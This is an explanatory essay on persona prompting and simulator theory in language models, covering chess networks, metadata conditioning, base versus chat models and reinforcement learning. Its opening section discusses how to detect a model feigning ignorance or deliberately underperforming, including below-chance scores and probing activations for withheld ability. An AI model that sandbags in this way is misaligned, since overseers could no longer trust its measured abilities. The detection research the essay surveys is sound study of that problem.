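One sign that a model is withholding knowledge is that the knowledge affects something else it writes. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) paired real items with invented ones and asked personas to rate them. Personas that supposedly didn't know a real item still tended to rate it above its invented counterpart. The model couldn't have learned an invented item's reputation, so its knowledge of the real item probably influenced the rating. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*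 (2026) tested characters who couldn't hear a remark or didn't understand its language. Open models used the content of the remark in most replies, even though most of these models correctly identified what the character could perceive. Most of the commercial models kept to the character's limits. They played the role better, but the information may still have had an effect inside the network.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance, using 470 yes-or-no forecasting questions and nine models. It told the models to use only knowledge from before a certain date. If they could set later knowledge aside, they should do equally well on events from before the end of their training and on events after it, which they know nothing about. As the title indicates, the pretence didn't work. Marks and colleagues' imaginary Alice, who knows about the Olympics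 and lies, would fail this kind of test, whereas Bob might pass it.

The pattern of errors can also suggest that a model is hiding what it knows. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 10 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below that, and the easiest way to get it is to recognise the right answers and avoid them. But a shared misconception can also produce a score below chance. Students who believe that a ball's acceleration is zero whenever it stops will choose the same wrong option every time, without hiding anything. Testers therefore have to check whether the wrong answers follow from a mistake that people make, and whether the scoring program has read the answers correctly.

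Errors can also be suspicious because they are too uniform. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) found that a model given different student roles tends to play one generic student, whose accuracy depends on the model and the prompt. Real pupils differ much more. In an example from Senthil Kumar and colleagues, the weak student correctly works out that a father is five times as old as a nine-year-old, but slips in the last step, adding up the nines to get 44. A pupil who had misunderstood the problem would more likely have gone wrong earlier.

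A more realistic error is harder to interpret. Someone drives 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres per hour, then another 60 kilometres at 60 kilometres per hour. The average speed is 40, because the 120 kilometres take three hours, but many pupils would average the two speeds and say 45. *HACHIMI-II* argues that to predict this mistake, a model must know both how to calculate an average speed and where the pupil goes wrong. That may be true of a model deciding which mistake a particular pupil will make, but a model can also get 45 by adding the speeds and halving the total, without computing 40.

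Balog and Bakken's alternative to the fifth-grader prompt is a program that has the model note down a limited number of statements from the text, then answer using the notes without the text. The model therefore can't look up any fact it didn't note. This brought the results closer to those of real pupils, though the model still had all its other knowledge and could sometimes infer what was missing.

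The simplest test is to drop the role and ask again, but this can't show whether the ability was absent under the role or withheld. The weights haven't changed, so the model should recover in a fresh conversation either way. Recovery shows only that the question wasn't too hard for the network. Recovery while the role stays in place is more informative. ChatGPT-3.5 largely recovered when the disabled persona was also made a lawyer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a weak student rose from 74% to between 88% and 90% when the prompt added the student's race. But the extra words may have changed which character the model was playing.

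Looking inside the network avoids this problem. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the chess moves of players at a stated skill level. When set to a low level, it chose weaker moves but still represented the chess concepts that the researchers measured, and they could recover stronger moves from its internal states. The network was therefore withholding at least some of its ability. The paper warns that language models may not work the same way. To find out, researchers would have to look for the right answer in a language model's activations while it plays the child and gives the wrong one.

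## Does naming a skilled author make a base model more skilled?

Simulator theory is hard to test on chat models, because an expert role has little room to improve their performance, and a poor score when they are told to act as a seven-year-old may only mean that they are following instructions.

A base model has no default assistant persona. A line such as "by a professor of physics" is part of the text the model continues, not an instruction, and it makes some continuations more likely than others. If the theory is right, signs of a skilled author should improve the continuation, and signs of an unskilled one should make it worse.

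Chess is a convenient place to look for this effect. Researchers can train a network on nothing but records of games, which makes it a small base model that knows only chess. Players also have ratings, which measure skill much more precisely than a job title does. The usual system, Elo, predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

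A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

### Estimating skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The larger one, with 50 million weights, was given only the moves as text, without the rules or the players' ratings, and learned to predict the next character. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal. It scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, which Karvonen rates at about 1300.

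Beginners and masters make different chess moves, so a network that can tell them apart should predict their moves better. Karvonen trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's activations whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a classifier trained on the activations of a network with random weights, so training had given the network some estimate of skill.

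To find out whether this estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill ones. Adding the difference while the network plays should raise its estimate of the players' skill, and subtracting it should lower the estimate. The larger network then played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level in each condition:

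| Start of the game | Estimate lowered | No change | Estimate raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

By the Elo formula, raising the estimate in normal games added about 20 points to the network's rating, and lowering it subtracted about 490. Karvonen suggests that raising it helped so little because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the level the network could play at. The comparison also overstates the difference between the two effects, because Karvonen lowered the estimate in 15 of the network's 16 layers, or stages of calculation, and raised it in only five.

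The games with random openings are better evidence for simulator theory. Random moves look like terrible play, and the classifier labelled 99.4% of these games low-skill. Raising the skill estimate more than doubled the network's score, a gain of about 230 rating points. Steering can lower a score just by disturbing the network, but that wouldn't explain such a large gain. Apparently the network could already play better, and the opening had led it to predict bad moves. Even with steering, it scored well below its normal level, perhaps because the positions themselves were strange.

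### Putting the rating in the prompt

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, put both players' ratings in front of every game. Their network, Allie, has 355 million weights and learned from 91 million fast games played on Lichess in 2022. Few games exist for any exact rating, so Allie learns only two vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, and mixes them:

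rating vector = γ × weak vector + (1 − γ) × strong vector, where γ = (3000 − rating) / 2500

A rating of 1750, for example, uses equal parts of each.

Allie then played people online, with the rating input set to match each opponent. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, and at 2136 against players rated about 2500. The weights were the same throughout, so changing the rating input moved its strength by about 1,000 points. By the Elo formula, Allie at the stronger setting would score over 99% against Allie at the weaker one.

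However, 2136 is well short of 2500, and Allie scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. It reached 2528 when it searched ahead, trying about 50 continuations per move on average and more in positions where a person would think for longer. Strong players find many of their moves by calculating, and a rating in the prompt gives the network no extra calculation. Search helps Allie in roughly the way that writing out its working helps a language model. Allie always received a rating, so the experiment has no baseline equivalent to a prompt without a role.

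A rating in an ordinary English sentence is closer to a role prompt. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) froze the weights of a strong chess network and trained an attached network to adjust its calculations according to a written description of the game. Move probabilities shifted fairly smoothly as the rating in the description rose, though small changes in wording could also noticeably alter the moves. UniMaia learned what the descriptions meant from games paired with them, whereas a general base model would have to learn the connection between "grandmaster" and good moves from whatever text it was trained on.

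Maia-2, the network in *Playing Dumb*, also takes a rating as input. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in its internal states with about 96% accuracy, and that accuracy hardly varied with the rating. To recover the stronger moves, the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move. This raised best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Accuracy still reached 80.0% when the retraining used only states from the highest rating.

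However, the researchers trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers did badly on positions that involved other concepts. A layer trained only on positions with a threatened queen might learn to move the queen, so the 82.8% figure may overstate how much the network had already learned.

### Bugs in the prompt

A base model can also pick up signs of a careless author from code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on public code. In one experiment, the prompt showed the models solutions to other problems before giving them a new one. The models wrote worse code when those solutions had subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

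*Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains this as unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code is more likely to be followed by more bugs, so a model that predicts the data well will tend to reproduce that pattern. Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts. They were better at programming, and perhaps also at detecting signs of a poor programmer. Imitation would also explain the instruction's weak effect, because a comment asking for correct code is poor evidence that the author can write it.

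Some results that look similar have a simpler explanation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models half-finished programs to complete. Depending on the model, between 41.1% and 54.9% of the completed programs worked when the first half had no bug, but only 0.5% to 3.1% did when it had a potential bug. A program that starts with a bug will usually fail unless the second half works around it, however skilled the author seems. The models often wrote the same second half with or without the bug, so in those cases they had not reacted to it. The Codex experiment is better evidence, because mistakes in earlier solutions don't prevent the new one from working.

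### Web addresses

A web address says something about the author as well, since a trivia site and an anonymous forum attract different writers. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a base model with 1.6 billion weights on web pages that each began with the address of their site. For the last tenth of training they left the addresses out, so that the model would also work without them. They then tested it with different addresses in front of the questions:

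| Address | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan (anonymous forum) | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster (trivia site) | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

On average, the trivia site raised scores by 3.5 points and the forum lowered them by 1.7. The gain was larger than the loss, as simulator theory predicts for a base model that usually simulates a non-expert author. Each test had about 1,000 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

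An ordinary base model, trained on the same text without addresses, gained almost nothing from having one in the prompt. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA. These raised the ordinary model's average from 55.7% to 55.8%, and that of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%. Both gains may be small because the prompts also contained five worked examples, which already showed what kind of text to continue. The prompts in the table had no examples, but they were tested only on the model trained with addresses, so we don't know how much an ordinary base model would gain from an address alone. An address did affect how the ordinary model wrote, since starting with Wikipedia's address made its text less toxic.

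Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string during training, and the resulting model did just as well on the ten tests. So in training, it was enough for the label to group pages from the same site. No page in the training data came from an address invented for a prompt, so such an address can help only if the network connects the words in it with the right sort of text.

Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling text without them. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in until the end of training, the model averaged only 50.3% on questions without an address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found something similar with artificial languages. Networks trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden context from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. When a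 label already identifies the author, training does less to teach the network to infer the author from the text.

### What reliable authors have in common

Unlike an address, which names one source, "expert" covers many people who know different things. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can learn a general truthful persona only if truthful authors have something in common. They tested this on small networks trained from scratch on made-up arithmetic, in which each operator had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful author would give 5 for 3 and 2, and an untruthful one would give 1. Every equation began with a label for its author.

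In one version of the data, two authors were almost always truthful and a third almost never was. Four more authors appeared with only three of the four operators. When the network completed equations with the fourth operator, it gave mostly true answers for the author who had been truthful on the other three. In another version, the first three authors were each truthful about a different pair of operators. The network then tended to give false answers on the fourth operator for the author who had been truthful on the other three, because the most similar author in the data was wrong about the fourth. The network extended an author's truthfulness to a new operator only when the data contained authors who were truthful in general.

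Joshi and colleagues also looked for the answers inside the network. Whichever author was named, simple classifiers could recover the true answer at least 91% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time. For answers to an unrelated operation, the figures were below 48% and about 25%. The network seems to have computed both answers and selected one based on the author, much as Maia-2 appears to represent threats that it then does not respond to. However, the two answers were equally easy to compute. In the ball problem the wrong answer is easier, so a network imitating a child might never compute the right one.

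Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a larger model is less direct. They trained Alpaca, a model that already followed instructions, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. Human judges then rated 58.0% of its answers to unrelated questions from the same set as truthful, up from 31.7% before the training. Joshi and colleagues think the training made Alpaca answer every question as a truthful persona. But "no" is often the right answer in this set, and Alpaca may have learned to say it more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers went from 54.2% to 59.4%, a rise within the margin of error.

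### Playing better than anyone in the data

A network can outplay every player it learned from, even when the prompt names nobody. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), not the team behind Allie, trained three chess networks on Lichess games, one using only players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. None of the networks received any ratings as input. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how random the choice of move is. At 1, the program draws each move with the probability the network gives it, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable one.

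Suppose a position has one good move, and players of equal strength each find it 40% of the time. Their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over six bad moves, so each bad move has a probability of 10%. A network that learns these probabilities and draws from them will be right 40% of the time, just like the players. If it always takes the most probable move, it will be right every time.

This fails when the players share a mistake. Suppose another position contains a trap, so that 30% of players find the good move and 50% choose the same bad one. The most probable move is now always wrong, and the network does worse than any of the players. If a fraction *f* of positions are of the first kind and the rest contain traps, the scores are:

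one player = 0.4*f* + 0.3(1 − *f*)

most probable move = *f*

The network beats the players when *f* is more than one-third.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting, where every player contributes equally to every position, a model that samples moves from its learned probabilities can never beat the best player it learned from. Sampling at a low enough temperature can beat that player, provided that always choosing the most probable move would too. In their experiment, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish from 22.6% to 29.6%. The improvement came mostly from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the network was avoiding occasional blunders. They stress that lowering the temperature removes errors and gives no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

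The same limit applies to the ball problem. If most people whose answers are in a network's training data think that a ball has no acceleration when it stops, the network's most probable answer will be A. Lowering the temperature makes the network give that wrong answer more often. Naming a physicist could help, because it changes whose answers the network combines.

The third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players vary less, so they have fewer independent errors to average out. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the higher-rated data. But all this evidence comes from three networks, and 1500 may be about the highest rating a network of this size can reach. Karvonen's larger network also had 50 million weights, and it reached only about 1400 after training on games with an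 average rating of 1690. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured ratings differently.

### Naming an author better than any in the data

Some chess networks accept ratings that no human has. The scale in *Chessformer* (2026) runs from 0 to 5000, although the strongest people are rated about 3000. Like Allie, Chessformer represents each rating as a mixture of a weak and a strong vector. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that changing the rating therefore moves the input along a single straight line. A user can follow that line to a rating of 4000, but human games contain no examples of play at that level.

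Prompting with a higher rating than any in the training data could work if the network has learned a trend and continues it. Suppose the odds of finding a good move are 1 to 1 for players rated 1000, 2 to 1 at 1500 and 4 to 1 at 2000. Continuing the trend to 2500 would give odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% chance of finding the move, even if no player in the data was that good. But if players at every level miss a move equally often, there is no trend to continue, and a higher rating won't help the network find that move.

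The little evidence available suggests that such trends don't continue for long. UniMaia's training data had no ratings below 600, and when the prompt named a rating far below the usual range, its play regained some strength. Siu and Istead attribute this to the strong underlying network, so the same may not happen at the top of the scale. Karvonen found that raising the skill estimate too far made the network produce illegal moves and random characters.

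With ordinary text, the praise may also backfire, as with Jane and her IQ of 9,000. Text labelled "by the greatest physicist of the twenty-third century" is probably science fiction, so a base model may continue it as science fiction.

The general base models of 2025 and 2026 are far larger than any network in these experiments. Codex had up to 12 billion weights, and the model Gao and colleagues tested with web addresses had 1.6 billion. A larger network might infer so much about the author from the question that a name adds little, or it might respond more strongly to the name, as the larger Codex models did to bugs. A direct test would give a model the same physics questions after an expert's name, after a beginner's name, after a line that gives only the topic, and with no text before them.

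## How do a base model and its chat version differ in ability?

Chat training changes a network's weights, so a base model and its chat version are related but different networks. If the chat version scores higher, the training may have given it a better character, new skills or both. To isolate the effect of a prompt, we have to keep the same network and change only the text or settings around the question. We can change the role, the chat format or the thinking mode, in which some chat models write out long reasoning before they answer.

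For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a notebook file when a request for a poem lacked the chat format. The network could still write poems, but nothing in the text called for one. A model can also stop responding as the assistant within the chat format. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use to mark where text will go. It replied with many lines of Python, as if the conversation were part of a program.

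A chat model without its chat format is a poor substitute for its base model. In another test, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model completed the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Some of the assistant's preferences had evidently spread to text in the user's voice.

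Thinking mode lets the same network do more computation before it answers, but the answer doesn't always match the conclusion of the thinking. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5's working ended with 3 + 5 = 8 marked as correct, but its reply began by calling the equation incorrect.

### Exam scores and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's base model with the version further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from its first stage of training.

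This seems to count against simulator theory, in which chat training makes expert characters more likely. But an exam paper may already suggest a competent author, which would leave chat training little to improve. RLHF did greatly improve GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where the base model had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5. The theory predicts an improvement because many of the people who wrote the training text believe the misconceptions. However, OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

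Chat training also worsened GPT-4's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% should be correct.

Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 questions right. The first gives its answers a probability of 90% on half the questions and gets 45 of those 50 right. It gives 50% on the other half and gets 25 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The second gives 99% every time, so it is overconfident by 29 points. A user can use only the first model's probabilities to decide which answers to double-check. Real models can differ just as much in calibration. On medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% of the time for GPT-3.5.

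On part of MMLU, GPT-4's base model was well calibrated and the chat version much less so. A simple change could produce both this result and the equal exam scores. Suppose the base model gives the four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and chat training squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%. They become about 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%. The most probable answer stays the same, so the score doesn't change, but the model is now too confident. A switch to a more knowledgeable character should instead change the most probable answer on some questions.

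### Random numbers, games and poems

A chat version can do worse than its base model at tasks that need unpredictable answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four chat versions, at sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The chat versions strongly favoured 7, as people do, and Meta's chat version gave it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its answers were spread far more evenly.

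When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the chat versions most often gave ten different ones. The base model's lists most often had three repeats, about as many as a truly random list would have. Ten numbers drawn at random from 11 possible values would include about 11 × (1 − (10/11)¹⁰) ≈ 6.8 different ones on average.

In rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game, the models faced a program that could read their probabilities before each round and choose the best response. These are the results for the 70-billion-weight versions:

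| Version | Rock-paper-scissors: win rate minus loss rate | Hiding game: rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 points | 75.5% |
| Tulu, trained on example replies | −21.3 points | 53.1% |
| Tulu, trained on preferences | −34.0 points | 34.9% |
| Tulu, full training | −33.6 points | 33.2% |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 points | 31.0% |

A player who chose at random would score 0 in the first game and win about 86% of rounds in the second.

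West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems on four topics. On every topic, the base model wrote the most original poem and a chat version wrote the most pleasant one. Each winner was the best of 15 poems, five from each of three models, which favours a model whose poems vary a lot. When people chose by preference, the base model's poems had the worst median rank, although one of them came first.

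West and Potts conclude that chat training erodes abilities the base model had. They measured performance with one plain prompt per task, and a different prompt might recover some of what seems lost. A chat model can also write a program that picks random numbers, which would solve the first task. Chat training changed the probabilities of the model's own words, and a bias in those probabilities doesn't necessarily mean the model can't do the task another way.

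### Predicting other people's text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found a loss that was harder to reverse. They measured how well Llama 2, OLMo and their RLHF versions predicted existing text, using a score called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token))

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, news and scientific papers. Their perplexity was higher even on conversations with chat assistants.

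Li and colleagues trained both versions further on each kind of text, which tests whether the chat version still has the skill and only needs a prompt to stop writing as the assistant. The chat versions, which had been trained with RLHF, still lagged behind. A change of character alone should have been easier to undo, but longer training might restore the skill, so the result doesn't prove that it is gone.

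In exchange, the RLHF models became better at predicting their own text. Li and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. For a given prompt, the most common phrase of about ten words appeared in an average of 60% of a model's replies. Li and colleagues suggest that these fixed phrases serve as an outline that keeps a long answer coherent.

Researchers have mostly tested role prompts on chat models. If chat training makes a network worse at predicting writers who don't resemble the assistant, it may also make the network worse at playing them. Chat training could then partly explain weak effects from expert roles, and a base model might respond more strongly to the same prompts. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't test roles.

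### Many tries at the same problem

Developers now do much more training after the base stage than they did for GPT-4, and researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or brings out existing ones. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that it brings out existing ones. The article also gives the main counterargument, that researchers have improved models by training them on as many as 14.3 million instructions, which seems excessive if the models already had the skill. It replies that about a million prompts are enough for excellent results.

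A more direct approach is to let the base model try each problem many times. If it sometimes finds the solution, training may only have made that solution more common. Researchers use a score called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If its chance of solving a problem on each try is *p*, then for that problem:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Further training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

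| Tries per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The chat version is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can reach some solutions that the chat version no longer can.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models when they compared them before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised single-try accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%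 but lowered the share solved in 256 tries.

With so many tries, a model could reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest arithmetic problems that the models had solved. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The base model had produced correct working at least once for 24, and the trained model for 23. Pass@*k* is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions. Someone guessing at random would have a 99% chance of getting the ball problem right at least once in 16 tries.

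A base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's replies, which suggests that it could have written them itself, though this test used only two problems. The programming and image experiments started with models that had already been through chat training, so their results don't compare base models with chat versions.

Training a model to imitate a stronger one had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A Qwen model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model, even when both had many tries at each problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that it had learned new ways of reasoning. Chat training often includes imitation of good answers, so a finding about reinforcement learning doesn't cover all the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

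Later studies repeated the main result, though sometimes on weak evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-try score by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes, without qualification, that such training does not expand what a model can do. But on a test of 30 problems, the drop in pass@64 would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

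### Better answers without training

If training only makes a base model's good answers more common, a better way of choosing among its answers should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method that raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1. This favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability.

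Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, which can lead to a different answer than sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions. Suppose a model starts a physics solution with energy 40% of the time and always reaches the same solution. It starts with forces the other 60% of the time and reaches one of three solutions, each with a total probability of 20%. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4² with 0.6² at the first step, and starts with energy only 31% of the time. Karan and Du's method compares 0.4² with 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2², and starts with energy 57% of the time. Their method is less likely to choose a first step that is probable only because it leads to many solutions that are each improbable.

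There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly revises one draft. It picks a random point in the draft and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It usually keeps the version to which the base model assigns a higher probability, but it sometimes accepts a less probable one to avoid getting stuck.

On the MATH500 set of mathematics problems, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning. It did better than reinforcement learning on programming problems and when the models had several tries. It needs no training and no program to check the answers, but it uses far more computation per answer. Only one of the three models that Karan and Du tested had already been through chat training.

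The base model's own probabilities were enough to pick out better solutions, without any mention of expertise in the prompt. Like sampling at a low temperature, though, this method makes a mistake more common if that mistake is already the model's most probable answer.

### Does longer training add abilities?

The strongest replies to Yue and colleagues come from tasks in which a model acts in several steps. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air to search for information. After three rounds of training, the model's best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of 16. The trained model scored higher at every number of attempts tested, which the paper presents as evidence that it learned something new. But Yue and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts, and the original model might have caught up with more than 16.

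*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the answer depends on the task. Reinforcement learning did not expand the set of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-weight model could solve. On problems where the model had to look up one fact in order to search for the next, reinforcement learning raised the number it could solve by a net four, while training it to imitate expert examples of the same problems lowered the number by four. These changes are small. The explanation is that if the base model very occasionally combines two searches correctly, training can make this common enough to count as a new ability within any realistic number of tries.

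Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as having an ability. Someone typing at random would eventually produce a correct proof, but we wouldn't say they could do mathematics. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of tries. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that reinforcement learning can raise or lower the number of problems solved in a fixed number of tries, depending on the conditions.

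Longer training may do more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries. After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the researchers ignored format mistakes. They call this a modest gain in genuine reasoning. Better formatting can't explain the whole gain, but a higher single-try score can't establish a new ability, because the base model may already be able to solve the same problems with more tries, as it did with the 29.

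*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which methods its models had learned before reinforcement learning. It trained some models to solve problems by working forwards, some by working backwards, and some by choosing between the two at random. Each method suited one type of problem. Reinforcement learning then helped the models with a single method handle longer problems of the type it suited, but they made essentially no progress on the other type and did not develop the method they lacked. Models trained on both methods learned which to use.

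### Ciphers and chess

Marks and colleagues cite two studies on opposite sides of the dispute. In one, Guo and others (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining text. According to *Rashid* (2026), the models in that study could not consistently reason in encrypted text even when given the rules of a simple cipher. This suggests that later training can't easily add an unfamiliar skill, though more training might have succeeded.

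*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway and others, 2025) reports that, on many tasks, adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the gap between a base model and a fully trained one. Because so few weights can't hold much new knowledge, most of the ability behind that gain must already have been in the network. Small base models trained on difficult chess puzzles, however, seemed to learn the skill from scratch.

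A model that has a hidden ability and a model that lacks it can start with the same score and, after training, finish with the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by how much information they take in on the way:

information absorbed = Σ (loss on each new example − final loss on test questions)

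The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, measured before it trains on that example. A model guessing evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits. Suppose two models start there and finish at 0.2 bits. The first gets there after ten examples, so it has absorbed about 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples, averaging 0.9 bits above its final loss, so it has absorbed about 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 bits. The first probably needed only a hint about what to do, while the second had to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer format can also cause a quick early improvement.

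Other chess experiments also indicate that small language models have to learn the game. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) froze the weights of two models and searched for the prompt that best helped them predict chess moves. The prompts were made of artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words, so they could do more than any sentence about a grandmaster. The smaller model's predictions improved as the prompt grew to about 500 tokens, but even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) instead changed the weights of two similarly small models by training them on 1,000 to a million chess examples, and they learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems.

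A high score on chess puzzles may reflect a narrow skill. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) presents a model with 25 million weights that can only solve chess puzzles. The model beat recent chess-trained language models on beginner-level puzzles. The paper argues that these scores can come from matching patterns rather than understanding the game.

### Chat training as the choice of a character

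The persona selection model treats chat training mainly as the choice and refinement of a character. In the strictest version, training only changes how often the network plays each character it already knows. That version makes a prediction about repeated tries. If the base model plays the chosen character with probability *s*, then:

base model's chance of success ≥ *s* × chat model's chance of success

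Suppose the chat model solves a problem 90% of the time and the base model plays the same character 1% of the time. The base model then solves the problem on at least 0.9% of tries, so it has about a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

The base models in Yue and colleagues' study did catch up, as this predicts, but they would also have caught up if training had selected a problem-solving method and left the character unchanged. *Select and Improve* shows this kind of selection in models that had learned methods but no characters. A base model's success after many tries is therefore evidence that training selects something, but it doesn't show that a character is what gets selected.

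Other results count against the strict version. Choosing among existing characters would not teach chess to a network that couldn't play, or explain why a Qwen model that imitated DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version is somewhat too strong. They expect chat models to grow less like their base models as developers do more training after the base stage. They say they didn't notice their theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement.

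A comparison across model sizes suggests how the two views fit together. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* trained Qwen chat models on 29 examples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The training brought out much of the reasoning ability of the version with 32 billion weights, but the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse. The examples showed all three how a careful reasoner writes, but apparently only the largest could already do most of that reasoning.

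## Does a capability belong to the network, the character or both together?

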